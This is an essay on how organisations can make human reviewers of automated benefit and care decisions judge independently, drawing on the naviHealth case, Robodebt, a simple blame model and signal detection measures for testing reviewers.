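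Until someone runs that experiment, the best an office can do is borrow practices from aviation and medicine. The manager who introduces the system could tell the team that about 60 of its 1,000 monthly recommendations are wrong, and that finding them is the reviewers' job. In case discussions, the newest reviewer could speak first, before knowing the team leader's view. In a 2006 study of newborn intensive care units, Nembhard and Edmondson found that teams felt safer speaking up when their leaders invited and appreciated others' contributions, which indirectly supports these measures. Both are almost free, but they will fail if the manager reacts badly to the first override.

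### Whether a second reviewer helps

Adding a second reviewer may not make staff more likely to override a system's mistakes. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues repeated their simulated flight task with pairs as well as individuals. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. A later experiment with professional pilots also found no advantage for crews of two.

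Each pair worked together and saw the same aid, so these results don't rule out a benefit from separate readings. But separation is hard to maintain in practice. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines on children's wards in Australia, where hospital policy required a second nurse to check many of the doses. In nearly all these checks, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and the checks were not associated with fewer errors.

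If a first-year reviewer and a team leader share a case, neither should see the other's decision until both have finished. A second reading of 100 accepted recommendations, at 31 minutes each, would take about 52 hours a month, nearly half a week's work for the whole team.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, draws on sociology to argue that keeping reviewers apart also does harm, because expertise exists only in relationships. Professionals develop it by working with each other, with the developers of their tools and with the people their decisions affect. Most research and the AI Act instead treat oversight as a matter between one person and one system, as if the person had a fixed amount of expertise. If Banks is right, an office can't simply train a competent reviewer and put them in front of a screen.

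According to Banks, AI could weaken these relationships in two ways. A confident score or fluent text may discourage people from asking a colleague, and people who get used to agreeable machines may become less tolerant of criticism. On the second point, Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so.

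This essay doesn't test oversight, and it calls the link between oversight and relationships "inextricable", which is stronger than the evidence supports. Its point about flattery applies to chatbots but hardly at all to a system that only recommends stopping payments. Its point about asking colleagues is stronger. It fits the experiments in which people given AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know, and Rank and Jacobson's study of nurses who could talk to each other.

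Banks's argument is compatible with separate readings as long as the reviewers talk afterwards. The four reviewers could decide their cases alone, then spend an hour a week discussing the ones where they disagreed with the system or with each other. That would take about 17 hours a month across the team. The main risk is that the reviewers will defer to the most senior person in the meeting.

### The naviHealth target

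A target can discourage overrides even if nobody forbids them. The best-documented example comes from naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital on behalf of US health insurers. It has belonged to the largest of those insurers, UnitedHealth Group, since 2020. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million others and estimates how long they will need to stay in a nursing home. Nurses and therapists working as case managers follow the patient's progress, and a physician employed by naviHealth makes any decision to stop paying.

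*Finalist*, a collection of Ross and Herman's (2023) investigations for the health news site STAT, reports on internal documents that set targets for the case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' combined stays within 3% of the total days the algorithm predicted. In 2023, the limit fell to less than 1%. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, for example, their stays had to add up to fewer than 101 days.

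One case manager interviewed by STAT had 27 patients. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% margin would allow between four and five extra days across all 27. A nursing-home association told the US Senate about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days after the predicted discharge date. That is more than three times the margin for the whole group, so one such patient would put the case manager over it unless others left early.

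Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers pushed back on attempts to extend a stay and asked whether employees who kept trying needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company dismissed her for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on the number of patients. Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to its use as a deadline.

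UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care or encouraging staff to do so. It told STAT that the 1% target was one of several measures, and that missing it led supervisors to look for reasons. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, its term for the case managers, may approve care but not deny it. It says that only its physicians, who number about 122, may deny care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators, it says, use the tool partly to schedule their reviews.

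This arrangement is sensible in principle, and it resembles California's rule that only a qualified clinician may refuse treatment. But under the reported target, each extra day that a coordinator approves counts against that coordinator, while referring the case to a physician does not. Coordinators have much less real power to approve care if using it puts their jobs at risk. Physician review may not have corrected this. In 2021 a supervisor told staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

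UnitedHealth's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to a US Senate investigation reported by Healthcare Dive. The reported 3% target dates only from the end of that period, so it can't explain most of the rise. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*, the Senate investigators also suspected that much of the pressure on insurers' staff was informal and that insurers were unlikely to have documented it. A written target is therefore unusually good evidence of pressure, and the lack of one elsewhere is only weak evidence that there was none.

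### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle whose insurer stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue. Both depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

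In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and the physicians who make these recommendations (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, 2026). The company had objected that some of these records were irrelevant. The court found the coordinators' records "directly relevant", but refused to order the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee. An organisation that claims people make its decisions should expect a court to ask how it treated staff who disagreed.

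No court has yet decided whether the algorithm made the decisions. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the judge gave the patients another month to name their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps (later entry in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, 2026). Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool.

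For the benefits office, a comparable target would be an override rate below 1%. Each reviewer could then override at most two recommendations a month, although about 15 of those they see are wrong. To meet the target, a reviewer would have to let at least 13 wrongful stops through each month.

The obvious remedy is to keep agreement with the system out of targets and appraisals. Instead, a specialist could decide 20 of each reviewer's cases again every month and judge the reviewer on those. The case for dropping agreement targets rests on accounts like naviHealth's, because trials comparing offices with and without them are lacking. Deciding the cases again would take the specialist about 41 hours a month, and managers would lose a figure that takes no effort to collect.

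### Robodebt and the staff who objected

Removing targets helps reviewers correct individual cases, but some objections concern the whole system. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used simple data-matching, not AI. It compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records, often spreading the annual figure evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and could receive a demand to repay benefits they were entitled to.

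A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Staff who handled the debts objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told managers that the department was ignoring information it already held and raising incorrect debts. Early in 2017 she took her concerns to the head of the department. Officials responded to her, but the averaging continued until late 2019, when the government was losing a court case over it.

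Taylor had noticed the errors, understood them and spoken up, so assertiveness training would not have helped. The obstacle was higher up, where the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget. Managers at a benefits office that has promised savings from its AI system have a similar reason not to listen.

The remedy is to send such objections to someone who isn't responsible for achieving the savings, and to require a written reply that addresses their substance. Even that may fail, as when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, examined Robodebt in 2017 but did not settle whether it was lawful. An outside reviewer therefore needs access to the legal advice as well as the complaint. These reviews will cause delay and some embarrassment, since most objections will turn out to be less serious than Taylor's.

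### A simple model of blame

Blame can discourage overrides even without a target or a hostile manager. To illustrate with a small model, let *p* be the probability the reviewer assigns, after reading the file, to the recommendation being wrong. Let *A* be the personal harm to the reviewer from a wrong override, *B* the harm from a wrong acceptance, and *k* the effort of overriding.

An override costs the reviewer *k* for certain, plus *A* if the recommendation was right after all, so its expected cost is *k* + (1 − *p*)*A*. Accepting has an expected cost of *pB*. Overriding therefore pays only if

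*p* > (*A* + *k*) / (*A* + *B*).

With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *k* = 1, the reviewer has to be about 92% sure that the system is wrong. With *A* = *B* and *k* = 0, the threshold is 50%.

Staff can expect a larger penalty for a wrong override than for a wrong acceptance even if their manager punishes both equally. Suppose each mistake carries a penalty of 10 points. The office checks every override, so it catches every wrong one, but it learns of a wrong acceptance only if the claimant appeals, which happens one time in five. The expected penalty is then 10 points for a wrong override and 2 for a wrong acceptance. In the naviHealth lawsuit, the patients allege an even greater imbalance. According to Potter, they say that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals.

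To see how the threshold affects claimants, suppose the reviewers think the system is 95% likely to be wrong in each of 21 of the month's 1,000 cases, 70% likely in each of another 29 and 30% likely in each of another 67. They have almost no doubt about the other 883. If their estimates are accurate, each of the three doubtful groups contains about 20 wrong recommendations, or about 60 in all.

| Pressure on the reviewer | *A* | *B* | *k* | Certainty needed | Wrongful stops prevented | Correct recommendations overridden |
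|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding takes as much effort as a wrong acceptance costs | 10 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong overrides cost much more | 10 | 2 | 1 | 92% | 20 | 1 |
| Both mistakes cost the same | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong acceptances cost five times as much | 2 | 10 | 0 | 17% | 60 | 57 |
| Wrong overrides cost nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 | Any doubt at all | 60 | Up to 940 |

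If *k* is at least as large as *B*, a reviewer never gains by overriding, even when certain. The reviewer in the cook's case has read the insurer's letter and knows the rule, so *p* is close to 100%. Promising not to punish mistakes would do little for this reviewer, because the override wouldn't be a mistake. Making the override quicker and finding more of the wrong acceptances would both help. For a reviewer who is only 70% sure, *A* matters a great deal.

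A 50% threshold isn't necessarily right either. If wrongly stopping a payment is five times as bad as wrongly continuing one, the office should want reviewers to override whenever they think the system is more than about 17% likely to be wrong. Compared with the 50% threshold, that would keep 20 more claimants from wrongly losing their payments, but it would also let 47 more mistaken payments continue.

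The model leaves out conscience, which would add to *B*. If a reviewer in the second row minds a wrongful stop as much as 8 extra points of blame, the threshold falls from 92% to 55%. Such reviewers are valuable, but an office that relies on them to override the system still penalizes them for it through its incentives. Ross and Herman heard from case managers who felt they had to choose between their performance figures and their conscience.

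### What mock juries punish

Experiments with mock juries give some idea of whether *A* exceeds *B*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Some participants read a version of the case that didn't mention AI, and the rest read one of four versions that did.

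Participants were more likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had found the abnormality, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that they were less likely to do so if the radiologist had agreed with the AI. The patient suffered the same harm in both cases. In the model's terms, dismissing a correct alarm is a wrong override and missing an abnormality that the AI also missed is a wrong acceptance, so the result supports *A* being larger than *B*.

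The study covers only half of what the benefits office would like to know. The radiologist who dismissed a correct alarm resembles a reviewer who overrides a correct recommendation. But every radiologist in the study had missed something real, so there was no equivalent of a reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation, which is like acting on a false alarm. A jury might be much harsher on someone whose reliance on a machine led to an unnecessary operation. The participants also read short summaries and awarded no real money, and the study did not test whether fear of juries changes how radiologists read scans.

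Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. An office could therefore keep the system's error rates on file and attach them to every investigation of an override, as evidence that doubting the system was reasonable. The provider may dislike having its errors on record, and claimants' lawyers will want to see the rates.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, examined how the way work is organised affects blame. In the case presented, a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, once alone and once with the AI's result, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce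 Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

This gives reviewers a personal reason to record their own decision before seeing the recommendation, even though doing so did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial. But the second reading protected the radiologist and did nothing for the patient, so the office can't treat a procedure that makes reviewers feel safe as evidence that claimants are safe.

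### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, but a light on their control panel had misled them into thinking that a stuck-open valve was closed. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to handle a situation that years of automated flying had hardly prepared them for.

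In a less clear-cut case from 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. The blame had some basis, since the driver had been looking at a phone. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's weak oversight of its drivers, and most people struggle to stay attentive while watching a car drive itself for hours.

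Elish's argument seems to contradict the model, because an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure is punished heavily for accepting its output. The two are consistent if wrong acceptances rarely come to light. Most reviewers who accept a wrong recommendation never hear of it again, so *B* is usually low. When a case does reach the newspapers, the person whose name is on it takes the blame for everyone. Punishment that rare and arbitrary is unfair and does little to make other reviewers look more closely.

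Increasing all the penalties would not help much. If *A* rose from 10 to 100 and *B* from 2 to 20, with *k* still at 1, the threshold would fall only from 92% to 84%. Reviewers would probably also start to escalate everything, or leave.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements can fail in ways the human often cannot control, and that the law should consider how each one works when it assigns responsibility, to avoid "scapegoating". Even without such a law, before an office blames a reviewer for stopping the cook's payment, it should establish whether the letter was visible on the screen, how long the reviewer had for the case and what had happened to earlier overrides. If the answers point to the provider or a manager, the office should hold them responsible.

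This is fair to reviewers but has drawbacks. Investigations take longer, and the managers who choose systems and set workloads become answerable for them, which may be why few volunteer. A careless reviewer could also wrongly blame the screen design, so the office needs a log of what the screen displayed to check such claims.

### Protecting reviewers without encouraging careless overrides

Reviewers need to know that they won't be punished for an honest mistake. The ICO said in 2019 guidance, summarised by the legal blog Data Protection Report, that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system. Outside platform work, EU law gives them little explicit protection, so most reviewers have to rely on their employer for this assurance.

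Another precedent from aviation is the NASA scheme that has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others since 1976. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate acts. The scheme has received well over a million reports, which suggests that limited protection is enough to get people to report problems, though the total doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

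Unlimited protection would encourage reviewers to override too often. In the last row of the table, the reviewer faces no penalty for a mistaken override, so it is in their interest to override at the slightest doubt. Real people are more conscientious than that, but they also overestimate their own judgment. The car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment were wrong about two thirds of the time when they overrode the AI.

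Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues against human oversight of decision-support systems because people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the AI's advice less when it would help them most. Himmelreich recommends that decision-makers who know they have this weakness commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

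That would be a bad rule for the cook, because the system never processed the insurer's letter, but the office could adopt part of it. Reviewers could commit to accepting a recommendation unless they can point to a document, fact or rule that the system missed or got wrong. A doubt they can't tie to anything specific would go to the specialist.

The office could then promise that nobody will suffer for a mistaken override if they opened the file and gave a reason of this kind. It should hold accepted recommendations to the same standard and check the same share of them as of overrides. Checking equal shares addresses the imbalance most directly, because it makes wrong acceptances more likely to be found without increasing any penalty. However, the office now checks every override, perhaps 60 a month, and checking the other 940 decisions as well would mean deciding every case twice. It could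 instead check a fifth of each, which would take roughly 100 hours a month, but it would then miss some mistaken overrides that it catches today.

When a reviewer keeps making the same mistake, the specialist who finds the errors should first discuss them with the reviewer, then arrange more practice if they continue. If that fails, the office can withdraw the reviewer's authority for that type of claim. It should apply the same rule to a veteran who keeps accepting wrong recommendations. Otherwise, first-year staff will soon learn that accepting a wrong recommendation is safer than overriding a correct one.

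## Testing whether reviewers judge independently

An office that has trained its reviewers, given them authority and stopped punishing honest mistakes still doesn't know whether they catch wrong recommendations. The override rate is the figure it is most likely to have. A perfect reviewer in the benefits office would override 6% of recommendations, but so would someone who rejected 60 of 1,000 at random. That person would catch only about four of the 60 wrong ones and override about 56 correct ones.

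A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a reviewer who approves decisions without checking them or from a careful reviewer of a system that is rarely wrong.

### Override rates from the field

Clerks at Poland's job centres rejected just under 1 in 100 of the categories that an algorithm gave job seekers, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They were usually too busy to think each case over, and they worried that supervisors would punish them if anyone later challenged a decision. Some managers also discouraged overrides. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change, so confidence in the system is an unlikely explanation for the low rejection rate.

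The override rate may also understate disagreement. Clerks had to match job seekers' responses to preset answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different category could have chosen a different answer, and the statistics would have shown no override.

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. About 100 "validators" decide whether the tool's risk level fits the case. Jordi Camps, an official in the justice department, said that the validators agreed with the tool in at least 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The validators had some reason to doubt the tool, because a 2014 official report showed that it had rated 77% of the prisoners who later reoffended as medium or high risk, but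 also 43% of those who did not. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that more than four in five of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong.

Someone can be a real risk and never reoffend, so the validators shouldn't necessarily have disagreed four times out of five. The department has also revised the tool since then. But Camps's figure doesn't show whether the validators were right in the remaining 5%, and their value depends on that.

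Some judges disagree with their tools much more often than Poland's clerks do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a US tool for decisions about release before trial, followed them 70% of the time. These judges look more independent than the clerks, but they may have rejected good advice and followed bad. The 70% also does not measure the tool's influence, because judges who never saw its recommendations would have reached the same result in many cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends combining such rates with reviews of individual cases.

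### Skill and reluctance

An office that knows which recommendations were wrong can calculate a reviewer's detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects, and false override rate, which is the share of correct ones the reviewer rejects. It needs both rates because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for people who oversee AI. Gaube and colleagues also describe monitoring in these terms, as a search for clues that lasts until the overseer has enough evidence to intervene. The theory separates how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones (sensitivity, or *d′*) from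 how much evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting one (reluctance, or *c*):

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false override rate)

*c* = −[*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false override rate)] / 2

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z* is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −2 for 2%. Most spreadsheets have a function for it.

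A reviewer who rejects correct and wrong recommendations at the same rate has a *d′* of 0. When *c* is 0, the share of wrong recommendations a reviewer accepts equals the share of correct ones they reject. A higher *c* means the reviewer needs more evidence before overriding a recommendation.

In four months, each reviewer in the benefits office decides about 1,000 cases, 60 of them with a wrong recommendation. Suppose that a specialist has established the right answer to every one of them, and that three of the reviewers have these results:

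| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 60) | Correct recommendations rejected (of 940) | Override rate | Detection rate | False override rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 18 | 6.0% | 70.0% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 28 | 67 | 9.5% | 46.7% | 7.1% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 23 | 2 | 2.5% | 38.3% | 0.2% | 2.6 | 1.6 |

For A, *z* is 0.52 for the detection rate and −2.07 for the false override rate. Subtracting the second from the first gives *d′* = 2.6, and reversing the sign of half their sum gives *c* = 0.8.

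B overrides most often and would look the most independent in a monthly report, but 67 of B's 95 overrides were mistakes, so B needs training. C is as good as A at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, but demands much stronger evidence before acting. If C applied A's standard, 19 more claimants would keep their payments, but C would also make 16 more mistaken overrides. The office should find out whether C is on probation, what targets C has and what happened after C's last few overrides.

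Simpler scores would not show this. A decided 964 of the 1,000 cases correctly and C decided 961, so they look almost equal, although C let 37 wrongful stops through and A only 18. B decided 901 correctly, fewer than the 940 that a reviewer would get right by accepting every system decision. If the office ranked reviewers by the share of their overrides that were right, C would come first, with 92%.

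Reviewers shouldn't aim for a *c* of 0 when only 6% of recommendations are wrong. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the theory to people who check an AI's work, and give a formula for the best threshold. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the formula comes to

*c* = ln(*R* × *H*) / *d′*

where ln is the natural logarithm, *R* is the number of correct recommendations for each wrong one (here 15.7), and *H* is the harm of a wrong override divided by the harm of a wrong acceptance. If a wrongful stop is five times as bad as a payment wrongly continued, *H* is 0.2 and the best *c* for someone with A's skill is about 0.4. A is therefore a little too reluctant, and would save about six more claimants by making about 20 more mistaken overrides. C's reluctance would make sense only if wrongly continuing a payment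 were between three and four times as bad as wrongly stopping one. Few people in the office would defend that view, so pressure is a more likely explanation.

C's results could also reflect a gap in training that looks like reluctance. A third of the system's errors are misread insurance payouts, and C might have caught all 20 of those but only three of the other 40. The office should break the results down by type of error before it draws conclusions about C's manager.

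Reviewers with no overrides need separate treatment because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. Peh and colleagues use a common correction that adds half a case to each count and one case to each total. For someone who accepted all 1,000 recommendations, the corrected *d′* is about 0.9, only because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. The office should report zero overrides for these reviewers instead of a *d′* that implies skill they haven't shown.

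### Seeded cases

An office doesn't know the right answer to every case, but it can include test cases in a reviewer's ordinary work where it knows the recommendation is wrong.

Airports have used this method for more than two decades. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message that they have found or missed a test image. In 2005 Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger recommended that airports judge individual screeners only on a large amount of pooled data, and use a big, representative image library, because some threats are much easier to see than others.

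Inserted images test only the person at the screen. Undercover tests cover the whole airport checkpoint, and in 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. The benefits office should likewise run some test cases all the way through a practice copy of its software to check that an override keeps the payment going.

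A good seeded claim is a disguised copy of a closed one that the system got wrong, with the decisive document still in the file. The office should also include disguised copies of closed claims in which the recommendation looked odd but was correct. Peh and colleagues recommend the same mixture, because a test that counts only the errors caught rewards reviewers for being suspicious. They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test, and they have tried their grading only on simulated candidates, but this argument is sound without data.

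They also found that an AI model given both a draft and its source documents corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. A reviewer who pasted a file with planted errors into a chatbot might therefore pass the test without reading the file. The office would then be testing the chatbot, so it needs to know which tools its reviewers use.

The main weakness of this method is that each reviewer sees few seeded errors. If one file in 50 is a seeded error, each reviewer sees five a month and needs four months to see 20. A reviewer who catches 6 of the 20 has a measured detection rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. Catching 30 of 100 would narrow the range to between 21% and 40%, but would take 20 months. After 20 cases, only extreme results are informative. For example, if a reviewer catches none, their true rate is very probably below 17%, and the office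 should have a colleague check their decisions while they practise.

Seeding also makes errors more common, which makes reviewers more likely to spot them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Five seeded errors among 250 files raise the share of wrong recommendations from 6% to about 8%, so the reviewers' real detection rate is probably slightly lower than the rate measured in the test. A one-day test with errors in half the files would overstate their detection rate much more.

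### Testing staff without harming anyone

Reviewers should know that the office plants test cases, though not which ones they are. If managers tested them secretly, a first-year reviewer who found out would have good reason to doubt the promise that nobody suffers for an honest mistake. The office should agree with staff representatives on what data it records, who can see the data and when to delete them. In some countries, including Germany, the law gives those representatives a say. Individual results could go to the specialist who arranges training, while managers see only the team's figures.

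Claimants also need protection. If a reviewer accepts a seeded recommendation and the payment system processes the claim as real, someone may lose their rent money or get an alarming letter. The office should therefore never change the recommendation on a live claim. It should give seeded claims invented identities that the payment system will reject, reveal each test as soon as the reviewer has decided, and check every evening that no seeded claim is missing. Any telephone number in the file should reach a colleague who plays the claimant. The analyst must also leave seeded claims out of the error counts and any data the provider uses to improve the system.

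An office that can't guarantee all this should run its tests in the practice software. Reviewers will then know they are taking a test and will probably read more carefully than usual, but no claimant will be at risk.

A minimum override rate would be simpler than any test but useless, because a reviewer could meet a quota of 5% by rejecting every twentieth recommendation without opening a file. In 1,000 cases this would catch three of the 60 wrong recommendations and wrongly continue 47 payments. A reviewer could also meet the quota by overriding only small claims that nobody is likely to check. Reviewers can cheat on seeded cases too, by warning each other or by learning to spot the disguised claims from signs such as a lack of past telephone calls on record, so the office has to keep replacing these cases.

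### Blind second review

Seeded cases can contain only the kinds of error the office already knows about. To find other kinds, someone has to decide a random sample of real cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include accepted recommendations, because those contain the errors that reviewers missed. Appeals can't replace this check because, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out, people may not know how to object, or may fear that objecting will count against them.

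For reviewer A, a specialist could check all 60 overrides, of which 42 were right, and spend about 97 hours deciding 188 of the 940 accepted cases again. Reviewer A actually missed 18 errors, so this one-fifth sample would contain about four. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 20 missed errors and a detection rate of 42 out of 62, or 68%, which is close to the true 70%. But with only four errors found, the number missed could plausibly be from about 5 to 50, which puts the detection rate roughly between 45% and 90%.

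The specialist will also make mistakes. Someone who is wrong in 5% of cases would object to about nine of the 184 correct acceptances in the sample, more than twice the number of real errors the sample contains. So before the office counts the disagreements, a third person has to settle each one by finding the document or rule that decides it.

Some cases have no agreed standard of error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a tool that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to a job interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is numerical evidence of unfairness, but the overseer or a supervisor often has to judge whether the result is unfair. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to show that automation bias has swayed the overseer. The benefits office has the same difficulty when a case depends on whether a claimant's explanation is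 believable. It can't calculate a detection rate for such cases, but it can measure how often reviewers who work separately agree, and how far they move towards the system's recommendation when they see it.

### The same cases with and without the recommendation

To help find out why a reviewer misses errors, the office can give the same 40 closed cases to its junior and senior reviewers. Half the reviewers at each level see the system's recommendation only on cases 1 to 20, and the other half see it only on cases 21 to 40. Everyone decides each case once, so nobody can rely on memory. Because each set is reviewed both with and without recommendations, any difference in difficulty between the sets evens out.

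In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to estimate whether someone released from prison would return within two years. Participants could revise their answer after seeing the estimate from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. The two years had already passed, so the researchers could check the answers against what had happened. All groups became more accurate with the tool. Students and professionals in relevant fields, some of whom used RisCanvi in their work, were more accurate than people recruited online.

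They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. The benefits office could similarly ask reviewers to rate, confidentially, how doubtful they find each recommendation. Under the bell-curve assumptions, A and C would give a wrong recommendation a higher doubt rating than a correct one about 97% of the time, and B about 84%. Guessing would give 50%. The score does not depend on how readily a reviewer overrides recommendations, so it would help show whether C notices errors but accepts them anyway.

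Portela and colleagues note that participants in such experiments do not face the real consequences of their decisions. An office can include those consequences in its testing by comparing reviewers' results on a private test with their results on seeded cases at work.

| Private test, no recommendation | Private test, recommendation visible | Seeded cases at work | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
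| Poor | Poor | Poor | Knowledge of the rules, or information missing from the files |
| Good | Poor | Poor | Deference to the system's advice |
| Good | Good | Poor | Time, targets, rank or fear of blame |
| Good | Good | Good | Kinds of error that the tests did not include |

If juniors match seniors in the private test but catch far fewer seeded cases at work, and both have the same caseload, rank is a likely cause of the difference. Four reviewers are too few to establish this, but an agency with several hundred could do so. It could also fill a gap in the research by telling a random half of its reviewers that a senior manager has endorsed the system.

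### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Tests like these may well show that a review does not work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are unable to do the oversight that such policies assign to them. He also argued that requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

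Green therefore wants to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence, and approve or reject the proposal. Under these rules, the benefits office would have had to test its reviewers before it stopped anyone's payment.

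A 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen supports the pessimism. According to *Man and machine*, people who saw an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Sterz and colleagues describe a more basic version of the objection, which is that organisations often buy a system because they expect it to decide better than their experts, and then rely on those experts to catch its mistakes. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of RisCanvi and the Spanish police tool VioGén, concludes that the AI Act's oversight requirement is ineffective in practice. But it draws on laws, technical assessments and official documents rather than tests of reviewers, so it can't show how many errors they miss.

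"Unable" is too strong in general. Allegheny County's call screeners were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, as Green acknowledges, and *Man and machine* cites a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. A system that is better than a person on average can still be worse in cases where the person has a letter that the system can't read. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence on oversight mixed, and respond by working out when oversight can succeed. Gaube and colleagues do the same, but accept that oversight fails easily and may sometimes be impossible.

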